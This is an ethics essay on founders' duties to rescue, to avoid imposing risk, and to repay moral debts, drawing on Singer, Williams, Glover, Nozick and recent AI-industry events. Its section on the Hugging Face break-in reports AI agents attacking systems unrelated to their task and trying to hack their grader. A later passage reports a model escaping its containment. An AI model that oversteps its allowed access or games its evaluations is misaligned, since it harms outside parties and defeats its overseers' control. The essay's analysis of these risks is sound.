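If ten equally strong swimmers on a bank see someone drowning, they shouldn't all jump in, but together they must make sure that somebody does. But if one is clearly the strongest, she should go first, and the others should call for help and be ready to follow if she hesitates.

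Singer considers a donor who reasons that she owes the refugees only £5 because £5 from everyone in her circumstances would be enough. He replies that this would follow if the others were actually giving, but they aren't. Liam Murphy, in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), argues instead that nobody has to do more than a fair share just because others have failed to do theirs. Murphy's position looks harsh when a child is drowning, but Singer's looks exhausting after decades of famine appeals. Most of the causes that people want founders to pay for are like famine relief, because many other rich people and every rich government could pay too. A founder may owe a lot to such causes, but she owes it because she is rich, so an heiress with the same fortune owes as much.

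In the third case a swimmer has bought the only boat on a large lake. Until last week it lay on the beach and anybody could take it out. She paid a fair price for it and keeps it padlocked. Today a child is in trouble, too far out for anyone to swim to.

She obviously has to row out. But by buying the boat, she took away other people's means of making the rescue, which the lone swimmer's strength never did, so she can't say that she just happened to be passing. If she wants to keep the only boat, she has to keep it in working order, watch the water or arrange for someone else to, and leave the key with somebody when she goes away. If that is too much trouble, she can sell the boat or take off the padlock. Her duty has a voluntary element, buying the boat, that helps explain what it requires. *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism*, from the same blog as the essay on Goodin, accepts his claim that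 special duties needn't begin with a voluntary act, but adds that many of them have an element of this kind.

It would be different if the beach had never had a boat and she had built one, because nobody there would have lost anything. She would still have to row out to someone drowning today, just as the strong swimmer has to go in. But it is harder to see why she should have to keep watch all summer, at least until the town sells a lifeboat of its own because hers is there.

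Founders often build a product that wouldn't otherwise have existed, at least not so soon. But their voting control gives them power that other shareholders would have had under one share, one vote. Meta shareholders who worried about children's safety, for example, didn't have the votes to act on that concern. Because founders chose to have this control, they can't treat the duties that come with it as bad luck.

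### Cost, talent and meddling

Critics often say Singer's principle demands too much. Singer accepts that, given how much preventable suffering there is, people ought to work full time to relieve it, and he thinks this counts against our ordinary standards rather than his argument. Premise 3 doesn't require anyone to work full time to relieve suffering.

Financial cost is usually a poor excuse for a founder to neglect such a duty. An Anthropic founder who gave away 98% of her stock would still have about $400 million at the offering price, as well as her vote in Founder LLC. Losing control would feel like a great sacrifice to many founders, but nearly everyone else already lives without that control.

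Limited time and attention are a better excuse, since nobody can look into every harm that a company with a billion users might prevent. The boat example suggests that the owner's duty is limited to watching the water that only her boat can reach. The Pittsburgh notes describe a different limit, from the management scholars Lee Preston and James Post, who held that managers should do the company's basic work, deal with its unintended by-products and stop there. That is sensible advice about where to look first, but as a moral limit it would excuse a founder who noticed a deadly danger unrelated to her business and told nobody.

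The capacity principle also seems unfair to capable people. The strongest swimmer has to make every rescue, while people who never bothered to learn do nothing, and children who notice this may decide not to take lessons. Part of the answer is that the rescuer needn't bear the expense. The others on the beach can replace her ruined clothes, or take a turn when the rescue is easy enough for a weaker swimmer. The boat owner has less reason to complain, because she deliberately became the only person who could help.

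The worry about incentives applies to founders in one way. If a founder has to prevent only the harms she knows about, she has a reason not to study what her product does to people. The duty therefore has to include finding out about harms, just as a boat owner who sits with her back to the lake can't excuse herself by saying she saw nobody drowning.

The objection about meddling is more serious, because powerful people can easily use a duty to help to claim a right to rule. In 1906 Winston Churchill, then a junior minister at the Colonial Office, told Parliament that Britain's responsibility in South Africa was "directly proportionate" to its power there, and that Britain could therefore intervene on behalf of the African population. He may have had a good cause, but Britain had won much of that power by conquest, and most of the people he proposed to protect had no vote.

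Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Corporation in a Democratic Society* (1960) that letting companies pursue aims other than long-run profit gives them "undesirable and socially dangerous powers". The economist John Kay similarly argued in *The power and the glory* (2004) that a democracy must deny companies both the right and the obligation to pursue "widely drawn" social responsibility.

Both are right to reject a general mandate to improve the world, but the argument from capacity doesn't provide one. On most public questions a legislature is better placed than a founder, at least in its standing to decide, if not in what it knows, so premise 4 fails. The founder's duty is then to tell the legislature what her company knows and not to obstruct it. Doing nothing would also influence the outcome, just as the owner of the only boat decides whether the child gets help even if she stays ashore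 for fear of interfering.

This reply leaves the founder to judge what counts as a serious harm, and she may mistake a man floating on his back for a man drowning. She can reduce that risk by preferring help that people are free to refuse, such as a warning or a rope, and by asking others before she acts. *Universal Moral Core Principle 2*, a post on the blog Continuations, applies this to the heads of AI companies who say that they would slow down if it were up to them but that a worse rival would then win. Whether that excuses what they build is a separate question. The post argues that competition limits their power without removing it, since only a few people matter in the race, and that leaders who feel the pressure of responsibility can seek advice or give up some of their power. Only giving up some power fully answers Hayek's worry, because a founder who seeks advice can still ignore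 it.

### What Beth has to do

Suppose Beth's company notices, in hospital records that only it can search, that patients who take one supplier's drug keep arriving with overdoses. The most likely explanation is a mislabelled batch. Beth didn't make the drug and doesn't profit from it, and Heath's rules, which concern how she may make money, don't cover the case. But people may die, she can prevent it by alerting the hospitals and the regulator, and nobody else can see the pattern. Sending the warning will take her an afternoon and may start a quarrel with the supplier. She has a duty to send it solely because she has the power to help.

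Now suppose Beth comes to believe that hospitals treat too many old patients ahead of young ones, and changes her program to correct this. She may be right about the ethics. But hospitals and legislatures can decide that question and have a better claim to decide it than she does, so her power to change the program doesn't give her a duty to settle it for them. She can publish her reasons and try to persuade them.

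A founder in Beth's position therefore has to look for serious dangers that only her company can detect, and warn the people in danger and the authorities. She has to use her votes and her office to stop a serious harm when nobody else can overrule the people causing it. Because she chose to hold the only votes that count, she also has to make sure somebody can do these things when she is ill, distracted or dead. She doesn't have to give more of her fortune to hospitals than an equally rich stranger would have to. This argument alone doesn't require her to give up control either, as long as she does what only her control lets her do. If she won't, she ought to hand the votes to people who will, even if she got them fairly.

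## Responsibility for creating risk, and the reply that someone else would

People often make demands of technology founders because the founder's own company created the danger, whereas the strong swimmer did nothing to put the child in the pond. A company that has built a dam above a town must keep the dam sound because it created the risk. A passing engineer has no such duty, however skilled she is. Selling the dam doesn't entirely end the company's duty, since a builder who knows about a crack still has to tell the new owner and the town.

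A dam exposes the people living below it to a chance of drowning that they never agreed to. Philosophers call this risk imposition. The builder clearly bears some responsibility if the dam bursts, but the case is harder if it holds for fifty years and nobody drowns. Most of the argument over frontier AI is about risk imposition, because the worst harms that AI's makers warn of haven't happened and may never happen.

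### Why a chance of harm needs justifying

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the source of the Wilt Chamberlain argument, also asks how small a chance of violating someone's rights already counts as a violation. If any chance is too much, nobody may drive a car or boil a kettle in a block of flats. Allowing some risks requires a cut-off, and the idea of a right doesn't determine whether it should be one in a thousand or one in a billion. Nozick's partial solution is to let people do many risky things provided that they compensate anyone they hurt. This works for broken windows but badly for deaths, because the victims can't be compensated, and if a company killed everyone, there would be no surviving relatives to compensate either.

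One could instead allow any risk whose expected benefits exceed its expected harms. Planners often use this rule, but it leaves out who gets the benefits and who bears the harms. If the dam's expected benefit to a distant city exceeds its expected harm to the valley, the rule permits the dam, even if the people in the valley get no electricity and had no say.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson looked for a position between these rules in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He starts from a right not to be put in danger by other people, but allows exceptions when the danger is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to your advantage. Drivers, for example, all endanger one another, and in return each gets to drive. Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff surveyed the wider debate in *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions* (2012) and found objections to all the simple rules.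 Consent, a fair share of the benefit, and precaution are still useful tests, though none settles every case.

The best way to make a risk acceptable is to get consent from the people who bear it, as surgeons do. Anthropic's shareholders agreed to risk their money, and someone who lets an AI system run commands on her laptop has accepted some risk to the laptop. The rest of humanity has not agreed to any risk, but requiring everyone's consent would give each of 8 billion people a veto, which would also block ordinary projects such as dams. The workable substitute is a decision by institutions that people can influence and that are free to refuse.

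Founders have a stronger reply when they point to shared benefits, since a patient with an untreatable cancer may gain more from AI than any shareholder does. But the benefits are very uneven. Anthropic's founders have become billionaires many times over, while a healthy twenty-year-old in a country with few hospitals faces the same risk of a global disaster for much less benefit. Founders can answer that they would die in such a disaster too, unlike a dam owner who lives uphill. That is evidence of sincerity, but it doesn't excuse the risk to others, just as a bus driver who takes a mountain road too fast isn't excused by being on the bus.

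Precaution is largely about the order in which people do things. A careful builder tests the spillway before she fills the reservoir, even if she can't prove that the town is in danger. Waiting is dangerous too, as critics of precaution point out, because people will die of curable diseases during any delay. But people who wait can still go ahead later, which is impossible after an extinction. Precaution therefore favours a delay that produces something useful, such as a better test. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, similarly thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones available at the time.

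### Eighty million expected deaths

A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people comes to

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80 million expected deaths,

which is roughly the number of people who died in the Second World War. "Expected" here means an average over all the possible outcomes. In 99 cases out of 100 nobody dies, and in the other one everybody does, so 80 million is useful for comparing risks and useless as a forecast. It also leaves out everyone who would otherwise have been born later.

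Someone who cares only about the balance of benefit can use the same kind of calculation to justify the risk. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI halved that number, to use an invented figure, having it three years sooner would save 90 million lives. That is more than the 80 million expected deaths from a 1% chance of extinction, so a founder could claim that accepting the risk does good. Counting future generations would reverse the result. But few people would leave this decision to a private company even if they accepted the arithmetic, which suggests they care about more than the balance of lives.

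The risk also looks large for each person. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates industrial dangers, treats a one in 10,000 chance of death per year as about the most an industry should impose on members of the public. A 1% risk spread over ten years is about one in 1,000 per year, ten times that limit.

Several founders of AI companies have given figures well above 1%, though not always for extinction. In a podcast interview in October 2023, Dario Amodei put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25%. At an Axios event in September 2025, he gave a "25% chance that things go really, really badly". In March 2024, Elon Musk put the chance that AI "will end humanity" at about 10% or 20%, but added that "the probable positive scenario outweighs the negative scenario". His argument applies the balance-of-benefit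 rule without anyone's consent. Sam Altman has been vaguer about numbers. In January 2023 he described the bad case as "lights out for all of us", and that May he and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

An employee's estimate has attracted more attention than any of these. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science, which is research on making AI systems do what people intend. In September 2026 he wrote that AI could kill all humans and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, treated this as a threat. It was a warning, since Hubinger wasn't demanding anything, but it raises the question of why he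 continues to help build AI.

The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that such subjective probabilities of unprecedented events aren't measurements, and that some serious researchers put the risk at effectively zero. A 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, cited in Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, found a typical answer of 5% for extinction or something similarly severe. Amodei's "really, really badly" could cover disasters that most people survive, so multiplying his 25% by 8 billion could overstate the expected deaths. All these figures are for AI as a whole, including what rivals and governments do with it, so they don't measure how much risk any one founder adds.

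Even with those caveats, a founder's own estimate matters in judging her actions. If she believes the risk is 10%, she can't defend herself by pointing to colleagues who think it is zero. A founder who honestly believes it is zero has a better defense, provided she has looked at the evidence.

Scientists have asked before what chance of ending the world they would accept. Before the first atomic test, calculations by physicists at Los Alamos indicated that the explosion couldn't set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, told the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have stopped if the chance had been above roughly three in a million. Other physicists doubted that anyone had calculated such a figure. A three-in-a-million chance of killing the 2.3 billion or so people then alive amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

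### The break-in at Hugging Face

Some of the harm has already happened. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by itself, using software as a person would. Amodei's essay describes a swarm of them attacking targets unrelated to the task and trying to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. He says nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

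About a week after OpenAI made a similar announcement, Anthropic said that its own models had reached outsiders' computers during tests. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* reports that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring. According to Amodei, less severe incidents of this kind have happened across the industry.

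Hugging Face hadn't agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, and it gained nothing from the break-in. A human hacker who broke in the same way would breach a general duty. OpenAI's failure is somewhat different, because no person there told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Its duty was to contain them, as it is for anyone who sets something dangerous in motion. After the escapes, the companies added safeguards that would have been more useful beforehand.

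English law reached a similar view in 1868, in *Rylands v Fletcher*. A mill owner had hired contractors to build a reservoir, and the water burst through old shafts into a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner hadn't been careless himself, but the House of Lords still made him pay. Under the rule, someone who brings onto his land a thing likely to do harm if it escapes is liable for the damage if it does. A mill owner could cover that liability by buying insurance, which pays after the harm is done. No insurer could cover the damage from the swarm that Amodei describes, so a founder who takes his warning seriously has to put most of her effort into preventing its escape.

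### "If I don't, someone worse will"

The usual reply, known as the replaceability argument, is that refusing to build a dangerous thing changes nothing, or makes matters worse, because someone else would build it instead. Altman used it in May 2015, before OpenAI existed, when he wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In May 2023 Altman and two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published a defence of building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) despite the risks, which The Decoder summarised in *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. They argued partly that the cost of building it kept falling and the number of builders kept growing, so stopping it might take something like global surveillance.

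Many of the atomic scientists joined the American bomb project for the same reason, because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, left at the end of 1944, when he learned that Germany had given up its attempt. Almost all of his colleagues stayed. In June 1945 a committee of Chicago scientists under James Franck urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan, and predicted an arms race if it didn't. In July Leo Szilard collected 70 signatures for a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused publicly stated surrender terms. Truman probably didn't see it in time. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos and had not supported a demonstration, said in 1947 that "the physicists have known sin".

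These scientists worked for a government that owned the bomb and decided how to use it. Founders with voting control can't say that someone else makes the final decision. But Rotblat's case still shows that the excuse that someone else would build it depends on facts that can change, because he lost his reason for building the bomb when the situation in Germany changed.

Bernard Williams gave philosophers their standard example in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J.J.C. Smart. George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, is in poor health, has small children to support and can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague replies that if George refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will probably advance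 the research faster.

If only results count, George should take the job, and Williams thought something must be wrong with a theory that makes the question so easy. In his view, each of us has a special responsibility for what we ourselves do, rather than what others do. George's opposition to weapons research is part of who he is, and under the theory he must set it aside because of what another man plans to do.

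Jonathan Glover took the results more seriously in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He imagines a hundred armed bandits who come upon a hundred villagers, each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. At first, each bandit steals one villager's lunch. Later the bandits start to worry that this is wrong, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, yet all the lunches are gone. Glover concludes that even tiny contributions to a harm matter. By that reasoning, someone who makes a race slightly faster can't escape responsibility by saying that one company's effect is too small to notice.

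Glover was less dismissive of the claim that somebody else would act instead. He thought it could sometimes be a good reason, but wanted people using it to count the side effects of acting, including the example they set for others. He also discussed Alexander Solzhenitsyn's remark that a brave man can let the lie come into the world, but not through him. Glover thought someone who refuses to take part in wrongdoing, whatever the consequences, can end up caring more about himself than about the victims.

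The objection that refusing only keeps one's own hands clean has more force against founders than against George. Williams can say that George's life is his own and that he needn't spend it reducing other people's weapons research. A founder who claims to act for humanity has already made the results her concern, and she can't consider only her conscience if refusing would leave everyone in more danger. Her version of the argument that someone else would do it therefore depends on whether refusing would increase the danger.

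### A race with invented numbers

Suppose several careless companies are racing to build a powerful AI system, and how dangerous the system is depends on who builds it first. A careful newcomer is deciding whether to enter the race. The numbers in this example are invented.

If the newcomer stays out, the risk of catastrophe is 10%. If it enters, it has a 30% chance of leading, in which case the risk is only 5%. But it also makes the race faster, so if a rival wins, the risk is 12% instead of 10%. The total with the newcomer is

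0.30 × 5% + 0.70 × 12% = 1.5% + 8.4% = 9.9%.

Entering helps, just. Now suppose the extra speed raises the rivals' risk to 13%:

0.30 × 5% + 0.70 × 13% = 1.5% + 9.1% = 10.6%.

In the second case, entering does harm even though the newcomer is as careful as in the first. If the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, entering saves 8 million expected lives in the first case and loses 48 million in the second.

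In general, let *b* be the risk without the newcomer, *c* the risk if it leads, *p* its chance of leading, and *a* the amount it adds to its rivals' risk. Entering lowers the total only if

*a* < *p* × (*b* − *c*) / (1 − *p*).

With the numbers above, that limit is 0.3 × 5 / 0.7, or about 2.1 percentage points. Nobody can measure the danger of future AI to within 2 points, so an honest founder should be much less sure about entering than about how careful she is.

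A founder who understands the formula will want to raise *p*, the newcomer's chance of leading. If *p* is 50% and the rivals' risk is still 12%, the total risk falls to 8.5%. But the newcomer may have to move faster to get that chance. If this raises the rivals' risk to 15%, the total returns to 10%, the same as if the newcomer had never entered the race. Moving faster may also make the newcomer less careful. In the first version of the race, if its own risk rises from 5% to 7%, the total becomes 10.5%.

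Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic's founders set out to make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be without the company. He calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which the company shows that careful practices are possible and rivals copy them to win recruits and customers. He denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. In the example, if rivals copied enough to bring their risk down from 12% to 11%, the total would be 9.2%, a larger improvement than the first one.

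There is some evidence for this. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators almost as soon as Amodei announced it. But Amodei also concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and that the strategy partly works even for a company that isn't ahead. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws its rivals into both races at once, which isn't worth it if the "top" is still not safe enough. Neither gives a figure for *a*, which is probably impossible to estimate.

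The example also leaves out the founders who enter next. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and Musk, who helped found OpenAI, later started xAI to compete with it. Each new company added to the race and became one of the less trustworthy rivals that someone else cited as a reason to compete. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe a related problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). When several people separately judge whether an act would do good, and any of them can do it alone, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group. A founder who finds that other careful people considered the same race and stayed out should ask whether she is better than they are or only more optimistic.

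### What people did in 2026

Companies sometimes slowed down alone in 2026, so competition does not make restraint impossible. The journalist Alex Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model got out of the sealed environment meant to contain it. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost," as Altman and Brockman put it in OpenAI's late-November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*.

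Anthropic delayed pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model gets its basic abilities) for its next model from November until at least January. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment and was not a response to an incident (Landymore 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

These pauses were short and partial. Nolan reports that OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on 28 August, ten days after news of its first pause. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic continued smaller-scale research but said it would extend the delay if security wasn't good enough by January. So the pauses show that a leading company can stop for weeks and stay in business, but not that it could stop for two years.

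Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. The law Amodei proposes might require 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Anthropic's shorter wait makes sense if a long one helps only when rivals wait too. It is also convenient for Anthropic, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason explains the difference.

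Individual employees face a choice more like George's. In July more than 1,300 people at frontier companies signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, which asked for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. One engineer is easy to replace, but a thousand acting together aren't, which is the lesson of Glover's bandits applied to people trying to do some good. (Signing a letter is much easier than leaving, of course.)

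Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, saying that neither company was acting responsibly. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. He asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested, so he at least had no shares to promote.

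Coxon's departure probably did little to slow Anthropic's research, but his post drew more than 115 million views. Umoh, in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, uses the economist Albert Hirschman's terms to describe the choice as one between "exit" and "voice". Leaving gave Coxon a voice he wouldn't have had as an employee. Hubinger agreed with him about the danger but stayed to work on the problem from inside. Either decision can be reasonable for an employee. A founder has less excuse for treating the choice as a private matter of conscience, because she can change what the company does without leaving.

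Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* within days of the resignation. It asks the industry to slow down in three steps, and Anthropic committed to the first, outside evaluators. The other two need agreement, first among companies in democratic countries and then with China. According to Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat*, Altman had told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down but that he worried competitors wouldn't coordinate. Musk supported Amodei's call, though he thought research was unlikely to slow.

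Governments were less willing to slow down. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold China back.

Mark Zuckerberg disagreed with the other founders. ETV Bharat reported in September 2026 that he had implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and had pointed out that Meta delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. If he believes the risk is small enough for each company to manage alone, he neither needs the replaceability argument nor can use it. He also couldn't say that Meta's shareholders would force him to race, because they can't outvote him.

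Some critics think the calls to slow down are a commercial tactic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman, argues that giant companies can afford embedded evaluators but start-ups can't, so a safety rule may protect incumbents. Both are good reasons not to let founders write the rules, but they don't show that the danger is invented. It would also be odd for Coxon to give up his equity if he had a motive to exaggerate the danger.

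### When the excuse works

Suppose, in the dam example, that a careless firm will certainly build a worse dam if the careful builder refuses. The town is safer if she builds, so it has little reason to complain about her decision. It would have a serious complaint if she left out the warning siren and said that the other firm wouldn't have installed one either, because she could have installed it. The fact that someone else would do it can justify entering a race, but each later choice needs its own justification. For example, OpenAI can't excuse its agents' break-in at Hugging Face by saying that another company's agents would have broken in eventually.

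The excuse therefore works only if three conditions hold. First, someone else would build the technology about as soon and more dangerously. Second, the newcomer's carefulness outweighs the speed it adds, which in the invented race means keeping *a* below 2.1 points. Third, the newcomer has no better use for its position, such as getting the others to stop. The second condition is hard to meet for a small company that would never lead. A leading company can meet it more easily, but the third is harder for it to meet because so few companies lead that it has a better chance of getting the others to stop.

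A founder who uses this excuse takes on commitments, the first of which is to be more careful than her rivals even when this means giving something up, since her whole defence is that she differs from them. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead, and OpenAI makes the same kind of claim about its September pause. But a company's own account of what it gave up is weak evidence, because outsiders can't see what it would otherwise have done.

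She also has to want the race to end. Companies may be racing because none is sure that the others would slow down too, or because each wants to win and would keep going even if the others slowed down. These situations can look alike from outside. OpenAI describes the first in its November statement, where it complains of making safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. A founder in that position should welcome inspections and binding limits that apply to her own company. If she lobbies against them, she is helping to maintain the pressure she uses as her excuse. Sharma and Monalisa, writing in *The Indian Express*, point out that each company can think itself responsible while the race as a whole is irresponsible.

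Mowshowitz asks Amodei whether he would support an indefinite pause if it included everyone. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not get AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. Only the first reason relies on the claim that someone else would build AI anyway. The other two would apply even if Anthropic had no rivals. To that extent he is defending the risk itself, and he has to show that it passes the tests of consent, fair benefit and precaution, which he cannot do by pointing to worse companies.

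The last commitment is to say in advance when the excuse would no longer apply. Amodei writes that "if we ever came to believe differently" about whether safe AI is possible, "we would stop". Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. Both are serious promises, but neither specifies a result or a date that would oblige the company to stop, and the people judging whether to stop would have a great deal to lose by admitting that they should. Rotblat had an easier test because he only had to know whether Germany was building a bomb. A founder could set an equally definite test. For example, she could commit to halting training if her own researchers can't meet a stated safety standard by a stated day, and let somebody outside the company decide whether they have met it.

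## Whether founders are in debt to the public

A founder whose product never endangered anyone might still owe the public something if the public helped pay for her success. People who tell founders to "give back" usually assume this.

In April 2026 Palantir, a defence contractor, made the same claim when it posted a 22-point summary of *The Technological Republic*, a 2025 book by Alex Karp, its chief executive, and Nicholas Zamiska, its head of corporate affairs. Palantir sells data-analysis software to armies, police forces and companies, and three of its founders, including Karp, hold just under half of its votes through special shares. In *The Technological Republic, in brief*, Karp and Zamiska write that "Silicon Valley owes a moral debt to the country that made its rise possible." They then say that the "engineering elite" has an obligation to take part in the nation's defence. According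 to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’*, they argue in the book that the American software industry grew out of a partnership with government, and that few people in technology now acknowledge this.

### From a moral debt to a weapons contract

The argument needs roughly these steps:

1. The United States made Silicon Valley's success possible.
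2. People whose success a country made possible owe that country something.
3. What the country most needs from engineers is help with its defence.
4. So Silicon Valley's engineers ought to take part in its defence.

Someone could accept the first three claims and reject the fourth. A surgeon who trained on a public scholarship may owe her country something, and the country may be short of soldiers, but it doesn't follow that she has to enlist. The argument also needs a premise about who decides what the debt requires. If the country decides, Congress should speak for it, and the United States has had no draft since 1973. Karp and Zamiska call for universal national service in another of their points, but until the country adopts it, they are making that decision on the country's behalf.

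A defence contract is also a sale. Alan Mosley's *A Palantir Manifesto* (Libertarian Institute, 2026) mentions a $795 million Pentagon award for Palantir's AI work. Someone who owes her neighbour $1,000 can't settle the debt by selling him her car at the market price, though she could by selling it to him for $1,000 less than it is worth. A company could likewise repay the public by doing military work at a loss, but Karp and Zamiska don't propose this.

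Those who say founders are in debt to the public have a better argument for helping the country, based on its need and engineers' ability. In 2018, Google declined to renew its contract for Project Maven, a military AI project, after employees protested, and Palantir took over the work. A democracy may be in real danger if its best engineers won't sell to its army at any price. That reason to help would apply equally to an engineer who arrived from abroad last week and owed America nothing.

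Some critics agree that the debt exists but disagree about how to repay it. A columnist in Deseret News agrees that Silicon Valley owes the country a great deal, but wants it to repay the country "by ceasing to harm us", for instance by no longer fighting regulation or taking people's creative work. Those demands may be fair, but if the companies are doing wrong, they have to stop whether or not they owe anyone anything, so stopping wouldn't repay the debt.

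The blog post *A Republic, If You Can Build It* rewrites all 22 points to say that engineers owe their debt to the world and should repay it "in public goods, not in munitions", by repairing water systems, schools and rivers. Its author runs a company that makes pavement-cleaning and snow-clearing robots for cities, so he, like Karp, wants the industry to repay its debt with something his own company sells. People who decide how to repay their own debts tend to choose something they already have plenty of, though that doesn't make either man wrong.

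Mosley objects to the whole project. He sees a merger of state and corporate power in which a company proclaims a duty it profits from, and he calls conscription slavery. He says less about premise 2, the claim that benefits create debts, which is the premise that matters for founders in general.

### The neighbour who would not take his turn

The best support for premise 2 is the fair play principle, the claim that those who benefit from a shared scheme have a duty to bear their share of its burdens. Hart stated it in 1955, arguing that when people restrict their freedom under common rules, they have a right to the same restraint from those who have benefited. John Rawls named the principle in 1964 and required that the scheme be just and that the person have accepted its benefits.

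Suppose a town agrees not to water lawns during a drought. One resident waters his every night, and the taps still run because everyone else complies. He has wronged his neighbours even if his watering makes no measurable difference to the reservoir. He owes them the same restraint they have shown, not gratitude or a gift of equal value.

Nozick thinks the principle lets people force debts on each other. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* he imagines that 364 other adults in your neighbourhood set up a public address system. They post a list that assigns each person one day of the year to play records, read the news and tell funny stories. You have sometimes opened your window to listen, and enjoyed it. Nozick thinks you obviously don't have to give up your day when it comes, any more than you have to pay someone who throws a book into your house and then sends a bill.

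If Nozick is right, a founder owes nothing for benefits that simply came to her, such as growing up in a country at peace. But A. John Simmons pointed out in 1979 that receiving a benefit is different from accepting one. The neighbour in Nozick's story receives the sound from the loudspeakers whether or not he wants it. A founder seeks out the benefits she gets when she incorporates her company, applies for patents, and sues a rival in a public court, so she accepts them.

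George Klosko gave a different reply to Nozick, arguing that some goods, national defence above all, are so necessary that people owe their share toward providing them even if they never sought them. Karp and Zamiska could use this argument, but it would apply to every resident, including Palantir's cleaners as much as its executives, so it can't explain why engineers in particular owe military work.

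### What founders took

Mariana Mazzucato's *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013) is the best-known account of public money behind private technology. She traces the main technologies in the iPhone, including the internet, satellite positioning and the Siri voice assistant, to research that American government agencies paid for. A National Science Foundation grant supported the Stanford project where Page and Brin developed Google's search method. Fleming and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2019 that nearly a third of recent American patents relied on federally funded research.

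Mazzucato complains that taxpayers share in companies' losses but not their gains. In 2010 the Department of Energy lent Tesla $465 million, which Tesla repaid early, with interest. The government got no share of Tesla's later growth, though it lost most of a similar sum when the solar company Solyndra failed. But Tesla met the terms the government set, so it owes nothing more on the loan, and Mazzucato's complaint is about those terms.

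In *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020), Deirdre McCloskey and Alberto Mingardi reply to Mazzucato that paying for an ingredient is different from creating the product, and that taxpayers would have done something else worthwhile with the money. They are right that no official planned the iPhone. The armed forces wanted satellite positioning for navigation and weapons. But a debt for a benefit doesn't depend on whether the giver foresaw its use. A stronger objection to Mazzucato is that the government offered much of this research to everyone for free, and people who read in a public library don't normally owe it money beyond their taxes.

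The law has also helped founders. Limited liability protects their personal fortunes if the company fails. Section 230, a 1996 statute, generally protects American websites from being sued over what their users post, and Meta could hardly have grown as it did without it. Delaware's courts enforce the charters that give founders their extra votes.

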